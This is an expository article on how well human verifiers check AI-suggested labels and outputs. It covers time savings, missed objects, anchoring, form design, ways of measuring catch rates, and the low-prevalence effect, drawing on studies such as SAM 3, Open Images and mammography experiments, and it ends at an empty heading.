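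*The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google researchers produced 1.5 million boxes with the 2016 method. People accepted 48% of the model's first suggestions before it was retrained and 70% afterward. Each check took 3.5 seconds, but because people rejected some boxes, the team spent 8.5 seconds for each box accepted. Drawing a box by extreme clicking took 7.4 seconds and gave a closer fit, so people drew the other 13.1 million training boxes. Despite the looser fit of the checked boxes, detectors trained on them performed as well as detectors trained on drawn boxes for the same objects.

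*Beyond Active Learning* (Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2023) has the best timings for labels that name what is in a picture. Volunteers labelled about 100 pictures from each of four collections, using a tool whose suggestions were right half the time. Fixing a wrong suggestion took three to four times as long as confirming a right one. The tool recorded the total time spent on each picture, so the time for fixing includes both noticing the mistake and choosing the right label from a menu.

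Beck and colleagues assume that labelling from scratch takes as long as fixing a wrong suggestion, but they didn't time labelling from scratch. If they were right, suggestions could never slow annotators down, because noticing a wrong one would take no time. It seems more likely that a fix takes v + m, where v is the time to check a suggestion and m is the time to label from scratch. If fixing takes three times as long as checking, m is twice v, and the model has to be right more than half the time for suggestions to save time. If fixing takes four times as long, m is three times v, and the model has to be right more than a third of the time. A good model would easily pass either threshold on everyday photographs, but a weak one might not on an unfamiliar subject.

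Estimates of labour saved sometimes leave out the time spent checking. *TAU-Bench* (2026), a collection of labelled videos of unusual events, used a model to propose descriptions and object outlines. People accepted about 60% of these without repair, and the estimated correction time fell from 197.3 hours to 79.0. That is a fall to 40%, about the same as the share of suggestions that needed repair, so the estimate appears to include no time for checking the suggestions that passed.

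More seriously, the rule ignores errors that the verifier misses. Suppose labelling takes 6 seconds, checking takes 2, and 80% of suggestions are right. Checking first then takes 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 seconds per item. If the verifier misses half of the wrong suggestions, the time falls to 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6 seconds, so a careless verifier looks better under the rule even though a tenth of the finished labels are wrong. Beck and colleagues discarded every picture that a volunteer labelled incorrectly, so their timings can't show how common this is.

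Verifiers miss some errors because the suggested label sways their judgment, which is called anchoring, and others because they don't know the subject. In Open Images, people confirmed the name of each object before anyone drew a box around it, yet an expert found that 86% of the boxes labelled "bidet" had the wrong label, mostly because they showed toilets. A model retrained on such labels would learn to make the same mistake.

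### Items the model left out

A yes-or-no check covers only what the model has proposed. If the model labels four of the five sheep in a photograph, the verifier can judge all four labels correctly while the fifth sheep stays unlabelled.

Open Images shows how many objects can go unlabelled when people only check a model's suggestions. Image classifiers suggested which kinds of object each photograph contained, and people confirmed or rejected the suggestions. Two experts later searched 100 random photographs for anything the labels had missed. The confirmed labels covered only 43% of the kinds of object present, or 59% excluding objects that were very small or mostly hidden. When people knew that a photograph contained a particular kind of object, such as a chair, and had to draw a box around every example, their boxes covered 98.2% of the objects they should have.

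Acceptance rates can hide the same problem. In *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the full cycle on flowcharts and phone screenshots, retraining after every five pictures. By the end, people accepted nearly 100% of the boxes proposed for flowcharts but still had to add about 20% of the items themselves. For screenshots, they accepted 77% of the boxes and added 40.6% of the items. A model can reach a high acceptance rate by proposing only the easy items, so a project also needs to count the items people add.

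Zhang and colleagues also trained an AI verifier to flag doubtful labels for a second human check. They made its training examples by altering correct labels, either moving the box or giving it the wrong name. The verifier scores one box at a time, so it can't flag objects that the model failed to box.

To check a box that the model has drawn, a person looks at one place in the picture and compares it with a description. To check that no boxes are missing, they have to search the whole picture with nothing to direct their attention. If they report that nothing is missing, no one can tell from that report whether they searched carefully or only glanced.

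One remedy is to make searching for missed labels a separate task. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robotics project, reviewers who checked the regions a model had drawn also had to count the regions it had missed, because omissions "would be invisible if reviewers inspected only the proposed masks".

Another approach is to have the model propose too many labels, which trades some omissions for false suggestions that a person can reject at a glance. Rejecting false suggestions was most of the checking work in *OpenVeil* (2026), a project to find and hide people in farm videos before release. One author reviewed 6,362 proposed boxes and removed 1,763, many of them around calves, but added only 18. The median review time was 0.6 seconds per frame, which is long enough to reject a box around a calf but perhaps too short to find a half-hidden person. A random sample of 300 training frames that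 the model had marked as empty of people contained one missed person.

### How SAM 3 divides the work

Meta built the search for missing objects into the procedure that produced the training data for SAM 3. Given a short phrase such as "striped cat", SAM 3 finds every matching object in a picture and marks its exact outline with a mask. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call the procedure a data engine. One model proposes phrases for a picture and another proposes masks for each phrase. The rest of the work has three steps, and in the all-human version each verifier did only one of the two kinds of checking:

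- **Mask verification.** The verifier accepts or rejects each mask, depending on whether it matches the phrase and follows the object's outline well.
- **Exhaustivity verification.** The verifier sees the accepted masks and decides whether any matching object still lacks one.
- **Correction.** If something is missing, another person adds or repairs masks until the set is complete.

A picture that passes the exhaustivity check skips correction. People can also reject a phrase such as "it" as too vague to mark, or say they are still unsure after looking the phrase up.

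Negative phrases, which deliberately describe things that are not in the picture, made up 88.5% of the data. The right result for a negative phrase is no masks. For example, a photograph of a grey Siamese cat might come with the phrase "tabby cat", chosen because an earlier version of SAM 3 wrongly marked something in response.

At first, people did all the checking, on 4.3 million pairs of a picture and a phrase. Carion and colleagues then trained two AI verifiers on those verdicts, one for each kind of check. The verifiers also learned from the corrections, since a mask added by hand was a good example of an acceptable one. With the verifiers' help, the next phase added 122 million pairs, and the team retrained SAM 3 six times during that phase.

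Carion and colleagues measured the effect on speed by having people label the same food and drink pictures in four ways. Neither SAM 3 nor the AI verifiers had trained on this subject. The table gives the average number of seconds of human work per pair.

| What people did | All phrases | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked everything, starting from the phrase alone | 90 | 236 | 71 |
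| Marked everything, starting from the model's masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| Did both checks, then corrected the failures | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Corrected the failures after AI verifiers had done both checks | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Showing people the model's masks saved only four seconds. Splitting the work into separate steps cut the time for negative phrases, which name objects that are absent, from 70 seconds to 30. It made almost no difference for objects that were present (205 seconds against 207). The AI verifiers helped with both and reduced the human time for a negative phrase to 6 seconds.

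The overall speed-up therefore depends heavily on the share of negative phrases. People were almost four times as fast with the full system as with the phrase alone when 88.5% of the phrases were negative, but they would have been about twice as fast if half had been. The food names also made negative phrases unusually slow for people to check, because they often had to find out what a dish was before they could say it wasn't there.

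In video, where a mask has to follow its object from frame to frame, checking and correcting the model's suggestions took 40% longer than working from the phrase alone (3,221 seconds against 2,307 for each pair of a video and a phrase). But people ended up with 9% more objects (1,860 against 1,700). Carion and colleagues explain that the suggestions drew attention to places where people might otherwise have overlooked something. Each additional object took roughly an hour of extra work. That may be worthwhile for a test set, where a missing label can make a correct detection count as an error, but it is harder to justify for training data.

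### Leaving people the failures

As SAM 3 and its AI verifiers improved, people stopped looking at most pictures and worked mainly on those that had failed a check. For video, the team chose clips where the model was likely to fail, such as crowded scenes in which it had lost track of objects. This makes each hour of human work more productive, but the remaining work gets harder, so a falling acceptance rate or a rising time per item doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse. When Konyushkova and colleagues simulated the 2016 method, the average time per picture rose after the first retraining because only the difficult pictures were left.

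The case for letting AI verifiers decide what people see rests on a comparison with human verifiers. For pictures that several people had judged, Carion and colleagues set aside one person's verdict and treated the majority verdict of the others as correct. On mask quality, the AI verifier agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for the person set aside. On exhaustivity, the AI verifier agreed 81.1% of the time and the person 81.8%. By this measure, the AI verifiers are about as good as a single person. But the measure is agreement with other people, so if everyone overlooks the same small object, a verifier that also overlooks it is scored as correct.

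Other results from the project suggest that missing objects remain the weak point. On a new subject, the AI verifier for masks usually did as well as people without extra training, but the exhaustivity verifier, which checks for missing objects, did worse until it had thousands of human examples. The team also trained SAM 3 on food and drink labels that only AI verifiers had cleaned. It did worse than a model trained on labels that people had corrected, which Carion and colleagues attributed mainly to missing objects that nobody had added. The gap eventually closed when they mixed in an equal amount of high-quality data on other subjects, much of which came from earlier human work.

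Sending people only the doubtful cases also makes a project's error figures hard to interpret. *iWorld-Bench* had people review only the video labels on which its three AI verifiers disagreed, and 98.8% of all the labels needed no change. That figure includes the labels on which the three models agreed, which the project assumed were correct. The models came from different families, so they were less likely to make the same mistake, but they could still do so. People would have to check a random sample of those labels to estimate how many are wrong.

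## How seeing the model's answer changes the verifier's judgment

When someone checks a suggested label, having already seen the model's answer can pull their own judgment towards it. This effect, anchoring, is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, a model then proposes 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the suggestion that the person moved:

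weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer) = (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Moving halfway is sensible if the model is about as accurate as the person and makes different mistakes. But people can't always tell which suggestions are good, so they move towards some of the bad ones too.

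Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate shown. The model's estimates influenced the final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did. The experts became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the model switched to a wrong answer after seeing a bad suggestion. They also relied on the model more when they were short of time.

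Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. An anchored pathologist may study the sample closely but start from the model's estimate of 50%, while one with automation bias hardly looks at the sample. Either bias can lead the pathologist to accept a wrong answer, and experiments often can't distinguish the two.

Verifiers' accuracy can depend heavily on whether the answer they see is right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.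 These gaps combine the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached without AI advice.

The order in which people see things also matters. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people saw a misleading number either before or after the relevant information. On average, those who saw it first got about halfway from that number to the true value, and those who saw it afterwards got about two-thirds of the way.

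Asking people whether a suggestion swayed them isn't a very reliable way to find out. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer product reviews and AI summaries of them. The summaries had more influence when people read them first. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had changed their opinions more.

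### An experiment with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators to test how much suggested labels change what people choose. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

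The control group saw only the excerpt. The other annotators also saw labels from GPT-4, presented in one of three ways: a line of text beginning "Suggested tags", the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlighting on the form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
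|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The highlighted labels produced the highest rate of full consensus, 38%. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the data. People labelling alone found 4 excerpts in which a speaker based a health decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's labels as text found 19.

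The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. With suggestions, they did no worse on test questions that checked whether they understood the task, and they reported more confidence in their answers. These results look more like anchoring than like people clicking through without reading.

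### Why reviewed labels flatter the model

Researchers test a labelling model by comparing its labels with reference labels from people. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

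Suppose a model attaches the label "mistrust" to 10 excerpts. People working from scratch also attach it to 10, but only 5 excerpts are in both sets. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. If people instead review the model's labels, accept 8 and add the label to 2 other excerpts, precision and recall rise to 80% and F1 to 0.8, although the model's output is the same.

Schroeder and colleagues found a jump of similar size. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from the control group and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. When they repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

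Scoring a model against a corrected copy of its own labels is bad practice, but people still do it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by AI agents, used a newer Llama model to label appeals to cognitive biases. Two annotators marked the labels they thought were wrong. To measure the model's agreement with each annotator, the study reversed the labels that annotator had marked and compared the model's original labels with the result. Any error that an annotator overlooked therefore counted as a correct answer.

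### Experts move too

Four policy experts also agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its suggestions, though crowdworkers with no background in the subject might be unusually easy to sway. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) had the experts do a similar task, assigning 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect), averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. GPT-4's apparent precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4%.

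Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts became much faster, going from 96 to 225 words per minute, excluding one expert whose work was interrupted. Their transcripts were long, so they had more time to save.

In an earlier stage, the experts had drawn up the list of topics. Two who worked alone produced 27 topics between them, while two who started from GPT-4's list produced 12 and mostly grouped or deleted its topics. After discussion, all four agreed on a final list of 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed. The experts insisted on keeping one of these five, policing and surveillance. People who start from a model's output are less likely to notice what it leaves out, as with the missing boxes in photographs.

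Four experts is a small sample, and both labelling experiments used versions of GPT-4 that are now about three years old. Current models make fewer mistakes, so following their suggestions should reduce accuracy less. The results are therefore better evidence that people follow suggestions than of how much accuracy they lose.

### Could moving towards the model be an improvement?

The annotators may have shifted toward the suggestions because the suggestions were right. Keeping 20 labels in mind is hard, and someone who has overlooked one may see at once that it applies when a model suggests it. The control group in New York was also a weak standard for comparison, since crowdworkers often disagreed about these labels. Rosbach's pathologists became more accurate on average, and in the Penn Treebank comparison, machine tags corrected by annotators were closer to the benchmark than tags made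 by hand.

A higher rate of agreement with the model fits both explanations. Experimenters can separate them by controlling what the model appears to suggest. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job applicants for interview, with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates they compared were equally qualified. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured either group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Because the experimenters had set the direction of the bias, people who followed it couldn't have been responding to better information about the candidates. However, someone who sees no difference between two candidates has little reason to resist a recommendation, so the effect may be weaker when a suggestion is visibly wrong.

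Another test is to have people compare the finished labels without knowing how they were made. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) did this for grammar in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, with three sets of labels for each of 360 sentences. For the first set, one person labelled the sentence by hand and a second reviewed the result. For each of the other two, another person reviewed the output of a different parser, a program that analyses how the words in a sentence relate. The reviewers were students with months of training, and they didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were reviewing.

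Each of the two parsers scored higher than the other when the reference labels were ones people had made by reviewing that parser's output. The first parser got 89.2% of words correct against labels reviewed from its own output, while the second got 84.9%. The second parser got 87.9% against labels reviewed from its own output, while the first got 84.4%. Their scores against hand-made labels were nearly the same, at 82.3% for the first and 82.1% for the second.

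For each sentence, a fifth person who had not worked on it then judged the labels where the sets differed. These judges preferred the hand-made label in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, the judges preferred the hand-made label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the same label, they preferred the hand-made one only 52% to 58% of the time.

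At least some of the changes in judgment in this experiment made the labels worse, and most of the harm came from suggestions on which the two programs disagreed. A project with two different models could therefore show suggestions only where the models agree and ask people to label the rest from scratch. People would still need to check a sample of the agreed labels, as with the video labels in *iWorld-Bench*.

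A developer may reasonably accept some anchoring in training data if a good model's suggestions make the data more accurate overall. Anchoring does more harm in a test set, where a mistake the verifier approved can also count against a rival model that got the answer right.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The way a form collects verdicts can also bias them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop*, with 2,784 participants and a task that had definite answers. (This is a different Beck from the one who timed the picture-labelling tool.) Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value, "according to the AI", for a particular year and type of emission, and participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

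They varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Some participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one.
- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, in which four of the values were wrong. People who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the wrong values, but also fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who did not have to. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

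This probably happens because an unsure verifier can accept with one click but has to find and type another value to reject. The extra work means verifiers need more doubt before they reject, which lowers both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Some of the drop in false alarms may have a better cause, since a person who looks for the right value sometimes finds that the suggestion was correct.

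Accuracy is a poor guide to whether this trade is worthwhile. Suppose the extra work lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 7. Accuracy would rise by about 2 points with four wrong values and three right ones, and by more than 6 points if only 5% of the values were wrong. In both cases, verifiers would miss a larger share of the errors than they would without the extra work.

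The other two variations made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best. Whether the first three values were right or wrong didn't change how much participants trusted later ones. Ten correct suggestions in a row, as in the mammogram experiment, might have a stronger effect.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI and automation less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, companies that choose AI enthusiasts to check AI outputs may be choosing the people most likely to miss errors.

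Participants were also less likely to catch errors that they could recognise only by knowing and applying the reporting rules. They caught 31% of these errors, compared with 82% of values with a wrong digit.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues recommend having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones, so that accepting a value takes the verifier no less effort than rejecting it. SAM 3's data engine divided the work this way. Alternatively, a form can make accepting take some work. Berzak's reviewers had to delete a marker beside each word to approve its labels, so they couldn't approve anything just by scrolling past it. They still anchored on the parsers' output, so equalizing the effort removes only one source of bias.

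### Getting an independent judgment

The most direct protection against anchoring is to have people judge first and see the model's answer later. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo does this when labeling what short sentences imply about the speaker, for example that someone who mentions their wife is an adult. Annotators make their own decisions before anyone considers the model's. A senior expert then reviews a random selection of labels and some of those on which the annotator and the model disagree. The annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence for a change. The model still helped find cases that people had overlooked.

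The Duolingo project shows that this order is practical, but it didn't measure how much anchoring it prevented. The second look can also introduce errors, as when Rosbach's pathologists abandoned correct answers. But because the first answer is on record, the team can count and examine such changes.

If people judge every item before seeing the model's answer, the suggestions no longer save time, because each item is labelled from scratch. A faster alternative is a blind control sample, in which people label a random selection of items without seeing the model's output. If labelling takes three times as long as checking, labelling 5% of the items this way adds 15% to the time needed to check them all. The team can then score the model against labels it hasn't influenced and see how much its suggestions are changing people's labels on the other items.

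*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test of whether seeing a model's emotion labels for Polish texts changes annotators' judgments. Two annotators reviewed the model's labels for 40 texts and agreed with them 70% to 80% of the time. When the team hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing them. That was a sensible way to decide, although a test with two people could easily misjudge the size of the effect.

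Hiding where a suggestion came from seems to do little to reduce its influence. In the New York experiment, annotators adopted suggestions about as often whether or not a note said the suggestions came from AI, and the grammar reviewers anchored on labels whose source they didn't know. Hiding the source might even do harm if it makes sceptical verifiers less cautious. It is more useful when someone must choose between two finished sets of labels, because a judge who knows which set people made by hand may favour it for that reason alone.

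### Why agreement can mislead

Projects often treat agreement among several people as a sign that a label is right. This works reasonably well when they judge separately, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each of five people, working independently, has a 30% chance of choosing a particular wrong label. A majority will choose it about 16% of the time, and all five will choose it about once in 400 cases.

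Now suppose all five are shown the wrong label as a suggestion, and this raises each person's chance of accepting it to 60%. A majority will then accept it 68% of the time, and all five will accept it in about one case in 13. Majority voting no longer removes most of these errors, and the five people agree with one another more than before.

The rise in full consensus from 8% to 38% in the New York experiment is therefore not evidence that the labels became more accurate. Neither is the high agreement (a kappa of 0.835) between the two annotators in *How Far Did They Go?*, who had both seen the model's labels first. Adding more verifiers who see the same suggestion doesn't solve this problem. A few people who label the item without seeing the suggestion can provide better evidence than a much larger group who have seen it.

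## Measuring how many errors the verifiers catch

Counting the outputs that verifiers reject is easy. Measuring their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they reject, is harder because it also requires finding the wrong outputs they passed. A team can plant errors, have someone repeat the check without seeing the first verdict, or ask an expert to decide the right verdict. All three methods tend to miss the errors that are hardest to notice.

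### Finding the missed errors

Seeded errors, like the spoiled boxes that Su and colleagues planted, give the most direct measurement. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers. They graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a figure in the abstract that differs from the main text in the second decimal place, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. The systems also reviewed a clean copy of every paper, to measure how often they raised false alarms. Almost all the systems caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, so the measured catch rate depends on which errors a project plants. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not match those that occur naturally.

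The main weakness of seeding is that planted errors can differ from the model's own. Invented errors don't include mistakes that nobody has thought of. A model's own mistakes also tend to fit the surrounding text, whereas an altered figure may clash with it. A project can plant real errors from earlier outputs instead, but only those that somebody eventually noticed.

Blind re-checking works on natural errors. A second person judges the same outputs without seeing the first verifier's verdicts, and the overlap gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose each verifier finds 44 real errors, and 19 of these are the same. The second verifier caught 19 of the 44 errors the first found, or 43%. If the second verifier's 44 errors are also 43% of all errors, the total is about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and counting how many of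 the next catch have tags.

The estimate goes wrong when both verifiers find the obvious errors and overlook the subtle ones. Suppose there were 100 errors and each verifier caught 44, but they had 40 in common instead of 19. The calculation would give a total of 48 errors and a catch rate of 91%, when the true rate was 44%.

In expert adjudication, someone with more knowledge or more time decides which verdicts were right. The expert needs to see a random sample of the accepted outputs as well as the disputed ones. What the expert already knows about a case can also affect the measured error rate. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) discusses studies in which reviewers re-examined earlier mammograms of women later found to have breast cancer. Estimates of how many cancers the first reader had missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly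 on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis.

### Experts checking an AI judge

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used seeded errors to test how well people check an AI judge. Their system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and they changed some of its scores by two points or more. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own. The experts were told that the system could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed any scores.

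The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, where a catch meant an agreement rating of 1 or 2. They also flagged 10% of the unaltered scores that were close to the right answer. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% when the planted score was two points off to 41% at three points. It was still only 55% at four points, the largest possible error, which turns the worst score into the best or the reverse.

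Even these rates may be too favourable. Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors if the experts' own opinions were unclear or if spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video, but natural errors aren't screened this way. In one biology video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. A planted error like this would have been discarded, because recognising it takes some biology.

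The study also shows how much results can depend on the adjudicator. One researcher set the reference scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI system's comments. The system's scores differed from these reference scores by 0.55 points on average, but from the experts' own blind consensus by 0.85. The AI's comments may have improved the researcher's judgment or anchored it. The results on planted errors are more secure, since the experts told those errors from correct scores about as well under four other ways of setting the reference.

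The experts rarely changed their own scores after noticing an error. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct score. Keeping their score was often right, because they had already scored the video themselves and had no reason to move towards a score they distrusted. But the revisions alone would have shown almost no difference between good and bad AI scores. The useful information was in the agreement ratings, which would prevent errors only if somebody acted on them.

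### What one verifier leaves behind

Suppose a verifier with the rates from EduPanel checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The verifier flags 44 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 866 outputs it accepts, 56 (6.5%) are wrong, compared with 10% without the check. Only 44 of the 134 flagged outputs, about a third, are actually wrong.

The same calculation works for any rates. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

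share of accepted outputs that are wrong = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

In practice, the project doesn't know e and sees only that the verifier flagged 13.4% of the outputs. This figure is a poor estimate of the error rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. A project that has measured both rates can correct for them:

e = (share flagged − f) / (c − f) = (0.134 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10) = 0.10

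The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate, though. If that rate were really 12%, the same number of flags would mean only 4.4% of the outputs were wrong. A team that measures the catch rate carefully but guesses the false alarm rate could badly misjudge the quality of its outputs.

### Adding a second verifier

Adding a second verifier with the same rates, and rejecting any output that either person flags, reduces the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to 4.1% but almost doubles the false alarms. This assumes that the two verifiers make mistakes independently, so a wrong output passes both with probability 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31%, and a correct output passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

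The gain disappears if the second verifier misses the same 56 errors as the first. If the two also raise the same false alarms, adding the second changes nothing. If their false alarms are independent, the second verifier removes more outputs, all of them correct, so the error rate among the accepted outputs rises slightly.

| Check on 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
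|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| One verifier | 56 | 90 | 6.5% |
| Two verifiers, all mistakes independent | 31 | 171 | 4.1% |
| Two verifiers, same misses and same false alarms | 56 | 90 | 6.5% |
| Two verifiers, same misses but independent false alarms | 56 | 171 | 7.1% |

*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) gives a test for whether misses are random. People looked for a letter T among many Ls and saw each display twice. Suppose a person missed a share P1 of the Ts the first time and a share P2 the second time. If the misses are random, the share missed both times will be P1 × P2. If the person always misses the same Ts, it will be the smaller of P1 and P2.

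When the letters stood out clearly from a plain background, people missed them almost entirely at random, but when some blended into a noisy background, people missed many of the same faint ones again. A second look therefore helps more with lapses of attention than with errors that are hard to see. Li and colleagues tested the same person twice, and two people may have less in common, but a project can test a pair of verifiers by giving them the same seeded errors. If each verifier misses 56% of the errors and their misses are independent, both will miss about 31%. A figure close to 56% would suggest that they tend to miss the same errors, which can happen when both are shown the same suggested label.

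Majority voting can also fail when each verifier misses most of the errors. Three independent verifiers who each catch 44% would catch only 41% by majority vote, although their false alarm rate would drop below 3%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when students classified images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more.

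### Why verifiers miss more when errors are rare

Those students missed a far smaller share of the cancerous cells when such cells were common. People are more likely to overlook what they are searching for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task designed by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. A verifier may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves and errors become rarer.

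Evans and colleagues tested the effect on experts doing their normal jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the daily work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They gave each case a made-up name and patient history, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. Because they added the cases slowly, the share of scans showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer.

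The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in practice were found by all six laboratory readers. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should, if anything, be more motivated in practice, where they think a real patient's health is at stake.

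The main reason seems to be that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be somewhat lower than the published one.

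This reluctance is understandable. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a verifier with the same catch and false-alarm rates as in EduPanel will flag about 4 real errors and 99 correct outputs. A verifier whose flags are wrong 96% of the time will probably start to accept outputs they are unsure about. That reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the catch rate.

The frequency of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, someone checking code might catch most common bugs but overlook a rare type of security flaw. However, nearly all of this research is about searching pictures, and the effect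 could be larger or smaller for people reading programs or reports.

Fewer errors can get through even when the catch rate falls. If a better model makes mistakes in 1% of outputs instead of 10%, and the catch rate falls from 44% to 20%, the number of wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 falls from 56 to 8. But the check now catches only 2 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 44, and a growing volume of outputs can cancel the improvement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

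### Seeding errors to keep verifiers alert

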